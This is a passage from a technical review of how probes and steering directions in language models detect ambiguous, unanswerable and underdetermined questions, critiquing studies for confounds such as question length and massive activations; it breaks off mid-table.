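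The dimension numbers come from the first version of Mistral 7B and from Llama 3, while Zhang and colleagues used slightly later versions trained for chat, the third version of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1. But Sun, Chen and colleagues found that chat training mostly leaves the positions of massive activations unchanged, and *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports similar peaks in Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports massive activations when the input begins with a start token, which marks the beginning of a text. It is unconfirmed whether dimension 1995 is one of the massive ones.

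The values of massive activations hardly depend on the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues left out the start token, so their texts began with different words, but the largest value in LLaMA2-7B still varied by only about 6% around its average. In the third version of Mistral 7B, Owen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, stayed at 4.99. Setting the same activations to zero raised it to 26 million, so the model depends on these activations but predicts text equally well when their values are fixed at the average.

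If the input begins with a start token, later words can't affect the activation at that token, so it is the same for every question and can't carry information about ambiguity.

### How an average can measure length

A constant at the first token becomes informative once researchers average over tokens. Suppose a dimension has the value *c* at the start token and values near zero everywhere else. Its average over *T* tokens is then about

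c / T

This depends only on the number of tokens. If *c* is 400 and each word and the question mark count as one token, "Who was the president in 1989?" has 8 tokens including the start token, so the average is 50. Adding "in Russia" raises the count to 10 and lowers the average to 40. Clear versions usually contain an extra date, place or name, so a probe can identify many of them by their lower averages.

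Massive activations in Mistral 7B can occur at the first punctuation mark, but *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that they moved to the start token when one was added to the beginning of the input.

The length explanation is an inference. Zhang and colleagues did not control for length, and they don't say whether their averages include the start token. If they left it out, the constant would drop out too, and the match between the dimensions would need another explanation. However, several of their other results also fit the length explanation:

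- The probes reach nearly their full accuracy before layer 5. Massive activations arise at layer 2 in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, according to Sun, Chen and colleagues and Oh and colleagues respectively.
- The selected dimensions show the largest differences in average value between ambiguous and clear questions. Dividing a number in the hundreds by slightly different lengths would produce such differences.
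- The probes transfer between AmbigQA and SituatedQA, and in both datasets the clear version typically has added words.
- The small probes labelled 89% to 98% of 1,000 TriviaQA questions as clear. Trivia questions tend to be long because they contain many identifying details.

The probes rarely called TriviaQA questions ambiguous, even though models of this size get many of them wrong. A rule that labels long questions as clear would do the same, so this result is not good evidence that the probes separate ambiguity from missing knowledge.

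Counting tokens would test the explanation without running a model. If dimension 2070 measures only length, a classifier based on token counts should be about 90% accurate on AmbigQA, like the probe that uses this dimension alone. That accuracy would be hard to reach using length, because some clear questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", are shorter than most ambiguous ones. If token counts did much worse, the dimension would have to carry something besides length.

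Even if the explanation is right, the full probe may detect some real ambiguity in other dimensions, since it was 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the small probes. Researchers could retrain it without the massive dimensions, or compare questions of equal length. For example, "Who exactly was the president back in 1989?" has as many words as the version that mentions Russia but is no clearer than the original.

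### Steering with the selected dimensions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the selected dimensions affect what a model does. They averaged the model's activations for each of 100 ambiguous questions on which it had abstained and 100 clear questions. They used the direction along which these 200 averages varied most as the steering direction. They then added it to the activations for 500 ambiguous questions that the model had previously answered, changing either all dimensions or only the selected ones. This table gives the percentage of new responses that GPT-4.1 judged to be abstentions.

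| Model | AmbigQA, selected only | AmbigQA, all dimensions | SituatedQA, selected only | SituatedQA, all dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 69 | 24 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 63 | 50 | 93 |
| Gemma 7B | 13 | 54 | 12 | 57 |

Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer some questions on which they had abstained, at similar rates (17% to 56%). Three dimensions in Llama therefore have a large effect on abstention. The two sets of questions used to compute the steering direction differ both in ambiguity and in whether the model abstained, so this effect doesn't show that the dimensions encode ambiguity.

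The responses after steering also look more like general caution than recognition of ambiguity. Gemma's response to a question about the current prime minister of Iraq was that it had no access to real-time information. Llama's response to a question about the most viewed video on YouTube was that it couldn't search for a specific video. GPT-4.1 was instructed to count such refusals as acceptable abstentions. Only Mistral's example, about which team has won the most men's world cups, mentions that the answer depends on context.

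Zhang and colleagues don't compare these effects with those of random directions of the same size. That comparison is especially important here because Owen and colleagues showed that removing massive activations can ruin a model's output. Zhang and colleagues also measure efficiency as the gain in abstention per dimension, and on this measure the selected dimensions do 10 to 100 times better than the alternatives. But a direction of greatest variation tends to have its largest entries in the massive dimensions, so changing these few may account for much of the total change to the activations.

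### Splitting uncertainty by clarification

We can also separate ambiguity from missing knowledge by clarifying the question and seeing how the model's answers change. If a question about Georgia's population specifies the country or the US state, a model that knows both populations will stop switching between two answers, while one that knows neither will remain unsure.

Entropy makes this comparison exact. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For a yes–no question to which the answer is "yes" with probability *p*,

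H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The result is in bits. It is 1 when *p* is 0.5, and 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. With more than one reading, the total entropy splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy once the reading is fixed + information the reading gives about the answer

The first part is the uncertainty that remains after clarification. The second, which information theorists call mutual information, is the uncertainty due to ambiguity.

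Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Without clarification, the probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. On either reading alone, the entropy is H(0.9) = H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are due to ambiguity.

The same calculation works for statements if you replace the probability of "yes" with the credence that the statement is true. Every row of this table except the last has an overall score of 0.5.

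| Case | Credence on each reading | Total entropy | After clarification | Due to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharān is in Nepal (small model) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The next toss of this fair coin will land heads | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Georgia has more inhabitants than Norway | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The worked example | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Georgia produces more honey than Norway | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
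| Georgia has more inhabitants than China | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike a single score, the split distinguishes the Dharān statement from the one about Georgia and Norway. But the last column measures how much the ambiguity affects the answer, so an ambiguous sentence can still score low. The honey statement has the same two readings as the one about inhabitants, but it gets only 0.03 bits because the model is nearly as unsure about each reading as about the two together.

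The uncertainty left after clarification isn't always a gap in knowledge either, since the coin statement has the same numbers as the Dharān statement.

The result also depends on the probability the model assigns to each reading. If it assigns 0.95 to the US state and 0.05 to the country, the total entropy for the Norway statement falls from 1 to 0.29 bits. All of that entropy still comes from ambiguity, but the ambiguity is harder to detect when the model nearly always interprets the name as the state.

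The formula also works for open-ended answers if researchers group different wordings of the same answer. It can then distinguish a model that alternates between the two Georgias from one that always answers about the state but gives a wrong figure half the time, even though a correctness probe would score them alike. Once the question specifies the US state, only the second model's answers still vary.

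### Methods that generate clarifications

To apply the split, researchers need a list of readings, which they usually ask a language model to write. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that do this or something similar.

| Method | How it separates ambiguity from other uncertainty |
|---|---|
| ICE | It generates several clarifications of the input, gets the model's predictions for each, and combines them to estimate the two parts. |
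| Spectral Uncertainty | It extends ICE by comparing answers by degrees of similarity in meaning. |
| CLUES | It goes from interpretations to answers in two stages, and measures uncertainty between interpretations separately from instability in the answers to each. |
| APA | It asks the model to clarify the question itself and measures how far the average entropy of its tokens falls. |
| BAG3 | It samples responses, groups them by meaning and proposes an interpretation for each group, to distinguish different readings from factual inconsistency. |

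ICE treats uncertainty from ambiguity as aleatoric and the uncertainty that remains after clarification as epistemic. These labels would be wrong for the coin statement, because its uncertainty comes from chance but remains after clarification.

All these methods depend on the quality of the clarifications. If a model's clarifications of "Georgia" leave out the country, the method will underestimate the ambiguity. A clarification can also supply knowledge the model lacks. For example, "Georgia, the US state with 11 million inhabitants" specifies which Georgia is meant but also reveals the answer, so the method would wrongly count the missing knowledge as ambiguity.

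These methods also need the same control for added words that truth probes need. If "the place called Georgia" reduces the spread of answers as much as naming the US state does, the reduction doesn't show that ambiguity caused the spread.

Zhang and colleagues tested a method that has the model rewrite each question more clearly and calls the question ambiguous if average token entropy falls by more than 0.5. Its accuracy was only 54% to 62%, far below that of the probes. But human annotators supplied the labels, so if the model recognised only one interpretation of a question labelled ambiguous, the lack of a drop would count as an error. Token entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. And if the probes relied on length, their higher accuracy doesn't show that activations are a better guide to ambiguity than answers are.

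### Ambiguity that depends on what the model knows

Tang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure ambiguity relative to a model. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous for a model that has learned about both films, but not for one that has learned only about the later film.

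The world ambiguity of a question is the number of correct answers it has across its interpretations. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a model can give. In the example, the question has a world ambiguity of 2, while model ambiguity is 2 for the first model and 1 for the second. On AmbigQA, larger and more capable models could give more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of giving all of them.

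To measure this, Tang and colleagues first define a valid clarification by three conditions:

- Uniqueness: the clarified question has exactly one answer.
- Faithfulness: that answer is also a valid answer to the original question. Asking who voiced Mowgli in 1967 is clear but changes the subject.
- Answer equivalence: clarifications that lead to the same answer count as the same.

If every valid answer has at least one such clarification, answers and groups of equivalent clarifications match one to one, so researchers can count answers instead of interpretations. Two readings with the same answer then count as one. For example, "Does Georgia have more inhabitants than China?" would not count as ambiguous, since the answer is "no" for both the state and the country.

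Their method, CircleClar, uses this match to check which answers a model really has available:

1. It asks the model several times to list all plausible answers to the question, and merges the lists.
2. For each answer on the merged list, it asks the model to write a clarified question that would have this answer.
3. It asks the model the clarified question several times.
4. It keeps the answer if the model returns to it more often than to any other, and often enough to reach a set threshold.

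Suppose a model lists Holloway, Johansson and Bill Murray as voices of the snake, and the method asks the clarified question for each answer ten times. If the model gives Holloway again nine times, Johansson eight times and Murray twice, a threshold of 0.6 would keep the first two. The estimated model ambiguity would be 2, so the model should ask which film the user means. If only one answer were left, the model should give it, and if none were left, it should abstain.

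Tang and colleagues tested CircleClar on AmbigQA, on a cleaned-up version of it, and on requests that a model had to turn into database queries. CircleClar recovered the set of available answers better than the other methods in 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the two question-answering datasets, it always did better than asking the model for its answers.

The check selects for consistent answers, so it can keep a wrong answer that the model always gives. It can also be too easy to pass if the clarification gives away the answer, as in "Who voiced the snake in the film with Scarlett Johansson?"

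A model may have few available answers because it doesn't know that there are two films, or because it knows both films but not who voiced the snake in one of them. In the second case, asking which film the user means would still make sense, although the model ambiguity is only 1. When asked how much honey Georgia produces, a model may recognise both readings but have no answer for either. The model ambiguity is then 0, the same as for a question about Norminsk. Model ambiguity is therefore useful for deciding how to respond, but it combines ambiguity in the question with gaps in the model's knowledge, which a probe should separate.

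The distinction also matters for training probes, because AmbigQA's labels describe world ambiguity and so are the same for every model. A probe trained on these labels learns to classify some questions as ambiguous that the model may treat as clear. Uncertain statements pose the same problem, because their correct labels also depend on the model.

This casts further doubt on the probes of Zhang and colleagues. If models can give only some of the valid answers to AmbigQA questions, a probe that detected the models' recognition of ambiguity should disagree with the annotators fairly often. The probes were 91% to 95% accurate, which suggests that they use something in the text that doesn't depend on knowledge, such as length. The argument is not conclusive, because a model can detect that a question leaves out the country without being able to answer it for each country.

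A model may also detect ambiguity that its answers don't show. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie, who found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked whether it is, but answer it directly in ordinary use.

### A probe for each part

None of these studies trains a probe to predict the two parts of the uncertainty separately. Zhang and colleagues use a single label for ambiguity, and the clarification methods rely on the model's outputs.

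The entropy split could supply the labels for such probes. Researchers would sample a model's answers to each question with and without clarifications, and calculate the uncertainty due to ambiguity and the uncertainty that remains. They would then train two linear probes on the activations for the original question, one for each quantity. The test questions should cover every combination of ambiguity and knowledge:

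| | The model knows the answers | The model doesn't know the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | How many people live in Norway? | How many people live in Dharān? |
| Ambiguous | How many people live in Georgia? | How much honey does Georgia produce? |

The population questions about Norway, Dharān and Georgia have the same number of words, so length is less likely to affect the comparison, although a rare name may split into more tokens. If the model encodes ambiguity and gaps in knowledge separately, the ambiguity probe should score the Georgia question higher than the Dharān question, and the knowledge-gap probe should do the reverse. If both probes give both questions high scores, they may be detecting only that the model has no settled answer.

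If a model has no information about honey production, it will give much the same spread of answers whether the honey question is read as asking about the state or the country, so the entropy due to ambiguity will be close to zero. A probe trained on this quantity would learn to classify the question as unambiguous. To detect ambiguity even where the model lacks the answers, researchers could instead label each question by how many distinct readings the model can describe when prompted.

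## Underdetermined questions and statements: when the information given does not settle the answer

A question can have a single clear meaning and still have no answer in the information given. For example, a prompt that says only that Maria's sisters live in New York, Kingston and Toronto doesn't settle the question "Which of her sisters is Maria visiting?" Researchers usually call such questions unanswerable, and probes can detect them well. But questions can be unanswerable for several reasons, and researchers have not yet established whether language models encode these reasons separately.

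### Three reasons why a question has no answer

| Reason | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits a quantity. | A baker makes 6 trays of muffins, donates a quarter and sells the rest for $2 each. How much money does this raise? | The number of muffins on a tray |
| The passage omits the fact. | A passage says that Norman architecture in England came before Early Gothic. What came after Early Gothic? | A longer passage |
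| Nobody knows. | Did we invent math or discover it? | Nothing that a user could supply today |

The muffin and architecture questions are underdetermined because one more fact in the prompt would settle each. But the question about mathematics would remain open no matter how much a user added, and it is also unclear what would count as "inventing" mathematics.

The architecture question shows that a question can be underdetermined even when the model is confident of the answer. The passage doesn't say which style followed Early Gothic in England, but the model may have learned that it was the Decorated style. A probe for missing information should still label the question unanswerable from the passage, while a probe for uncertainty should not flag it.

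### A direction for unanswerable questions

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) looked for a direction that marks questions a passage doesn't answer. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, with 4,000 questions from each of four datasets, half of them answerable. One dataset, RepLiQA, uses documents that are not on the web, so a model can't answer from memory.

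The prompt asked the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. The researchers then found a direction in three steps:

1. At each layer, and at each of the tokens between the user's message and the model's reply, they computed the difference in means between unanswerable and answerable questions.
2. They added each of these candidate directions to the model's activations and measured how likely the model became to start its reply with "un", the first token of "unanswerable".
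3. They kept the candidate with the greatest effect, which was always near the middle layers.

The measure in the second step is the average of

log p − log(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability of "un". It is 0 if *p* is 0.5, and about 2.2 if *p* is 0.9. To classify a new question, Lavi and colleagues measured how far its activation lay along the chosen direction and compared the result with a cutoff.

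On new questions from the same dataset, this did slightly worse than logistic regression. Its average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 84% for Llama and 82% for Gemma, compared with 87% and 88% for logistic regression.

The direction transferred better to other datasets than logistic regression did. The share of unanswerable questions the direction caught fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression. The direction's F1, which also penalises false alarms, was 1.8 to 11.9 points higher on three of the four target datasets. On the fourth, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, logistic regression's F1 was 8.4 to 12.2 points higher.

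These comparisons depend on the cutoff. When Lavi and colleagues chose a new cutoff for each target dataset, the transferred directions scored only 2.6% lower on average than directions from the target dataset itself. The ordering of the questions therefore carries over between datasets, although the cutoff doesn't. The cutoff for logistic regression may also have transferred poorly, but Lavi and colleagues didn't choose a new one for it.

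Lavi and colleagues also inspected 100 of the direction's errors. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels in the datasets. In another 12, the answer appeared in the passage but not clearly in the context of the question. The probe's real accuracy may therefore be somewhat higher than its score.

### Steering makes models decline answerable questions too

Adding the direction had a large effect on how often the models abstained. These are average percentages over both models and all four datasets.

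| Steering | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards "unanswerable" | 96.8 | 95.2 |
| Strongest push away from it | 19.4 | 2.0 |

Lavi and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the direction influences the decision to abstain. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents missing information. They chose the direction because it made the word "unanswerable" likely, so a large effect on abstention is unsurprising. With the strongest push, the models also declined nearly every question that the passage did answer. This could mean that the models now represented the passage as lacking the answer, or only that the push triggered the reply the prompt had suggested.

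The directions worked to some extent on questions without passages. On SelfAware, a dataset that includes philosophical questions, subjective questions and scientific questions without a consensus, their F1 scores were 71% to 79% with a new cutoff and 46% to 57% without one. On CREPE, which contains questions with false assumptions, the scores were 59% to 62% even with a new cutoff. The weaker result on CREPE makes sense because a question with a false assumption is not underdetermined, since the right response is to correct the assumption.

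### Transfer between kinds of unanswerable question

The result on SelfAware suggests that missing facts and questions nobody can answer may share a signal. Kamiński and colleagues tested this more directly in October 2026 using two datasets for each of the three reasons.

| Reason | Datasets | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits a quantity. | SUM and UMWP | Mathematics problems that lack needed information; in SUM, each is a slightly edited version of a solvable problem |
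| The passage omits the fact. | SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | Questions about a passage; in MuSiQue, a similar but unhelpful paragraph replaces one that the answer needs |
| Nobody knows. | SelfAware and KUQ | Questions about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and similar matters |

Each dataset supplied about 600 questions, half of them answerable. The six models were Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 31B, Ministral 3 8B and Granite 4.1 8B. For each model and dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt, then applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

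| Training and test data | AUROC across models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average over four datasets) | 0.94–0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, in both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in both directions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes therefore transfer well when the datasets share a reason for being unanswerable. Differences in wording don't explain the results on mathematics and passages. Within those datasets, a classifier based on word counts scored 44 to 72 AUROC points lower than the probes (a perfect score is 100). Word counts are of little use in SUM and MuSiQue because the answerable and unanswerable versions share most of their words.

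How well probes transfer between mathematics and passage-based questions depends on the layer. For each model, Kamiński and colleagues used the layer where probes performed best on average when trained and tested on the same dataset. When they chose the layer using four datasets, probes transferred between mathematics and SQuAD 2.0 with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94. Between mathematics and MuSiQue, the AUROC ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. At 0.17, the probe usually ranks an answerable and an unanswerable question in the wrong order, much as some truth probes reverse true and false on negated sentences.

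### Does "nobody knows" have its own direction?

The probe's near-chance transfer from SelfAware to SUM may be due to what it learned from SelfAware, rather than to models representing "nobody knows" separately from "a quantity is missing". SelfAware's answerable questions come from existing trivia collections, while its unanswerable ones were written separately. A classifier based on word counts tells them apart with an AUROC of 0.94, so a probe could succeed on SelfAware by recognising trivia questions, which would not help it on mathematics problems.

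KUQ has the same problem because it was built by combining questions in the same way. A word-count classifier also scores 0.94 on KUQ, and one trained on either KUQ or SelfAware scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. Good transfer between the two datasets could therefore reflect a difference in style that both share.

Kamiński and colleagues checked whether the apparent separation remained after three changes to the analysis. The next table gives the AUROC of the transferred probes, followed by a comparison of angles in degrees.

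| Model | SelfAware to SUM | The same, word cues removed | KUQ to SUM, six-dataset layer | KUQ to SUM, four-dataset layer | Extra angle | Extra angle, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 5.2 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 8.2 | −0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 6.2 | −2.4 |
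| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 15.9 | 0.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 10.0 | 1.4 |

**Removing word cues.** New probes were trained on activations after removing the part that word counts predict. They still separated the two classes within SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, so the models encode more than the vocabulary. They also transferred better to SUM. In Gemma 4 12B, the AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.80, which suggests that the original probe failed on SUM largely because it relied on wording. In Granite, it rose only to 0.53.

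If "nobody knows" had its own direction, a probe trained on SelfAware should also transfer better to KUQ than to mathematics. With word cues removed from both comparisons, it did in four of the six models, though by only 0.02 in Qwen3.5. In both Gemma models, it transferred better to mathematics.

Kamiński and colleagues had set 0.65 as the upper limit for poor transfer. KUQ probes stayed within this limit on SUM in five models when the layer was chosen with six datasets, but exceeded it in three when the layer was chosen with four.

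**Rescaling the coordinates.** The "extra angle" in the table is the angle between the SelfAware direction and the plane containing the mathematics and passage directions, minus the angle between those two directions. All three are difference-in-means directions. A positive value means that "nobody knows" differs more from the other two kinds of question than they differ from each other. The value was positive in all six models at first.

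These angles depend on the scale of each number in the activations. Suppose two directions are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are 37 degrees apart. If the first number typically varies three times as much as the second, dividing the first by three puts both on the same scale. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. Kamiński and colleagues made a similar correction, called whitening, which also accounts for numbers that vary together. After whitening, the extra angle was negative in three models and indistinguishable from zero in the others. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue also reversed the original result in both Gemma models.

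They therefore call the question unresolved, which seems right. Rescaling removed the extra angle in all six models, but the other checks removed the separation only in some. The checks also can't fully correct the data, because subtracting word counts leaves other differences of style. A better dataset would pair each question that nobody can answer with an answerable one in nearly the same words, such as "Is the number of stars in the Milky Way even?" and "Is the number of planets in the Solar System even?"

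Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. Probes trained on mathematics and passages together had an AUROC of 0.68 on SelfAware in Ministral and 0.86 in Gemma 4 12B. These figures are optimistic because the researchers picked the layer that scored best on SelfAware. Still, they fit the explanation based on style. Mathematics and passages give a probe few word cues, so it has to learn something else, and this partly carries over to questions that nobody can answer.

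### When the missing facts arrive during a conversation

In a conversation, a question can start underdetermined and become answerable as the user supplies more facts. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a mathematics problem, a programming task or a data record one fact at a time. They labelled each turn "underspecified" until all the necessary facts had appeared, which gave 1,661 labelled points.

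Probes trained on single questions did badly on multi-turn conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models tested. In the first one or two layers it was 0.77 to 0.85, but partly because the probes relied on surface features of the text. Even in those early layers, the probes indicated that the model had enough information one or two turns too early in 74% to 98% of conversations.

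Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93. But later turns are more often answerable, and a turn's position relative to the end of the conversation predicts the label just as well. When the researchers compared only turns with the same number, the probes averaged about 0.80, and a classifier using the word counts of the user's messages reached 0.79. The activations therefore contain information about whether a turn is answerable, but there is no evidence that they contain more than can be predicted from the words alone.

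A version of the muffin problem shows how hard these labels can be to predict. The user first mentions 6 trays. The probe gives a probability of 0.995 that information is missing, which prompts the model to ask how many muffins each tray holds. The user answers 12, the probability falls to 0.79, and the model asks for the price. The user replies, "The muffins I do sell go for $2 each." The probability drops to 0.35, so the model calculates $144. The user mentions donating a quarter of the muffins only after this, and the model corrects its answer to $108.

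The benchmark counts the third turn as underspecified, but $144 is a reasonable answer to what the user has said by then. Only the phrase "I do sell" hints that a fact is missing. The label depends partly on a script that the model isn't given, so some of the probe's errors aren't evidence that the model fails to represent missing information.

Detecting missing facts also did little to improve the final answers. The four models were tested asking a question each time a probe trained on conversations detected missing information. Two solved clearly more tasks than without the probe, one solved about as many, and one solved fewer. Replacing the probe with the true labels for whether information was missing raised the success rate by at most 0.08. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is using the clarifications they receive.

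### Underdetermined and inconsistent statements

For statements, underdetermination has an exact definition. List every way of assigning "true" or "false" to the statements involved, and keep the assignments that fit the information given. A statement is then

- true if at least one assignment remains and the statement is true in all of them,
- false if at least one remains and the statement is false in all of them,
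- underdetermined if it is true in some of them and false in others,
- inconsistent with the information if none remains.

The statement "Maria is going to Toronto" is underdetermined because it is true in one of the three remaining cases and false in the other two. The definition also covers statements about each other's truth. Here are three pairs of sentences, A and B.

| Sentence A | Sentence B | Consistent assignments | Status of A |
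|---|---|---|---|
| B is true. | A is true. | Both true, or both false | Underdetermined |
| B is true. | A is false. | None | Inconsistent |
| B is false. | At least one of A and B is true. | A false and B true | False |

In the second row, if A is true then B is true, which makes A false. If A is false then B is false, which makes A true. These statements are inconsistent because no assignment of truth values satisfies them, whereas underdetermined statements have more than one assignment that does.

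In the third row, only one of the four combinations of truth values for A and B is consistent. Trying all four reveals it, but following the references does not, because A depends on B, and B depends on both A and itself. This circularity makes the third row look like a paradox too.

### Solvable circles that models call contradictions

Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, tested whether models mistake such solvable circles for contradictions. The study used sets of four to six sentences that refer to one another's truth. The main tests covered 56 sets with exactly one consistent assignment, each in three versions:

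- The circular version is like the third row of the table above.
- The non-circular version replaces the references that close the circle with their correct values. In the third row, A would become "FALSE" and B would become "A is true or TRUE". The solution stays the same, but a reader can now find it step by step.
- The constraint version expresses the same conditions as logical formulas about named variables, without mentioning truth.

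Four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, received definitions of the four possible answers and could reason briefly before choosing one. The answer "inconsistent" was always wrong because every set had a solution.

| Version | Answered "inconsistent" | Answered correctly | AUROC of the truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 45% | 32% | 0.44–0.51 |
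| Non-circular | 14% | 72% | 0.69–0.85 |
| Constraint | 9% | 18% | 0.52–0.60 |

Models called the circular versions inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the non-circular ones. The difference was 57 points for Gemma-2-9B, 44 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 12 for each of the other two models. It was not statistically significant for Llama-3.2-11B. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the difference, since all four models assigned the circular text a higher probability per token than the non-circular text.

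Difficulty doesn't explain the difference either. The constraint versions were the hardest, but models rarely called them inconsistent and most often made the mistake of answering "underdetermined". Bae concludes that models treat a chain of references as a sign of contradiction when it never reaches a settled value.

The last column of the table comes from the activations. At each layer, Bae computed a truth direction as the difference between the mean activations for 64 true and 64 false arithmetic statements. Bae kept only the layers where this direction separated new true arithmetic statements from false ones with an AUROC of at least 0.90, then measured whether the activation at the end of the question already indicated if the statement was true or false.

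The direction often did so in non-circular sets, but mainly in the easiest ones. In 27 of the 56 sets, the values given in the statement are enough to settle it (e.g. "TRUE and TRUE"), and the AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. In the other 29, which require two to four rounds of reasoning, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.71. In circular sets, the direction performed at chance.

Bae gives two reasons against the idea that models answer "inconsistent" because they fail to work out the truth value. First, the direction also failed on the constraint versions, where models rarely gave that answer. Second, the difference between circular and non-circular versions was 31.0 points both in the easy sets and in those that need several rounds, although the direction worked well only in the easy ones. The models may also work out the harder values while writing their reasoning, after the point at which Bae read the activations.

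The full dataset also contains 36 underdetermined circular sets and 36 inconsistent ones, but Bae reports no separate results for the underdetermined sets and leaves them out of the truth-direction analysis. The published counts allow a rough estimate, because the underdetermined sets make up 36 of the 52 sets with several consistent assignments. In the other 16, the statement has the same value in every assignment. Models answered "inconsistent" in 170 of 416 responses (41%) to the 52 sets, compared with 64% for the inconsistent sets. Their answers thus only weakly distinguish sets with several consistent assignments from sets with none, and whether their activations do so better is still untested.

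### A sentence that no truth probe can classify correctly

Self-reference also limits what any truth probe can achieve. In *Truth is not a direction* (July 2026), Jansma proposed testing a probe on the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe outputs "true", the sentence is false, and if it outputs "false", the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. Adding a "neither" label doesn't solve the problem, because the probe can then be tested on "The probe does not label this sentence true." If it answers "neither", the sentence is true and the probe is wrong again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* makes a similar point about sentences such as "This sentence is not true." Scores between 0 and 1 help in some cases. If that sentence has the score *x*, it should also have the score 1 − *x*, so *x* is 0.5. But "This sentence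 has truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back. As an illustration, Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B with 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences correctly but gave erratic scores to paradoxical ones. The argument applies to every kind of classifier, so despite the essay's title it is not specifically about directions. It rules out a probe that is right about every sentence, including those about the probe, but sets no limit on accuracy for statements about other subjects, such as cities. Jansma accepts that truth probes can still be useful.

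## Do ambiguity and ignorance share a signal for declining to answer?

A chat model may reply "I can't answer that" both to a question about the invented city of Norminsk and to an ambiguous question about Georgia. A probe trained to detect ambiguous questions might therefore succeed by detecting that the model is about to decline. This risk is greatest at the last token of the prompt, where many probes read the activations, because the model computes the first word of its reply there.

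A model can also be in a state that calls for abstention and still answer, for example by inventing a fact about Norminsk. Or it may decline a clear question that it could have answered.

### Matched pairs for ambiguity and missing knowledge

In November 2026, Itai and colleagues compared the two states using pairs of questions that differ in one slot.

| Cause | Version to answer | Version to decline |
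|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | When did the 2006 film Casino Royale come out? | When did the film Casino Royale come out? |
| Missing knowledge | Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice? | Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie? |

To create ambiguous questions, a language model took clear questions from AmbigQA and either removed the detail that made each one clear or replaced its topic with a name that several well-known things share. For missing knowledge, it replaced real names in search queries with fictional names of the same type. It also checked the finished pairs.

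Itai and colleagues computed each direction as a difference in means at the last token over 64 pairs, then scaled it to length 1. Their main tests used Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation, and they repeated the steering on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each cause, they tested steering on 128 other pairs. Another language model judged whether each reply was an abstention.

In Qwen3-4B, steering had the largest effect at layer 20 for the ambiguity direction and layer 19 for the missing-knowledge direction. The cosine between these two directions was 0.163, which is higher than random directions would give, so they overlap a little. Itai and colleagues don't report split-half reliability, so sampling error may be part of the reason the cosine is so far below 1.

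### Steering for one cause affects the other

Adding the direction for one kind of question in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B decline questions of that kind more often, and subtracting it made the model decline them less often. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect. Each direction also changed how often the model declined questions of the other kind. Here are four of the published examples.

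| Steering | Question | Reply before | Reply after |
|---|---|---|---|
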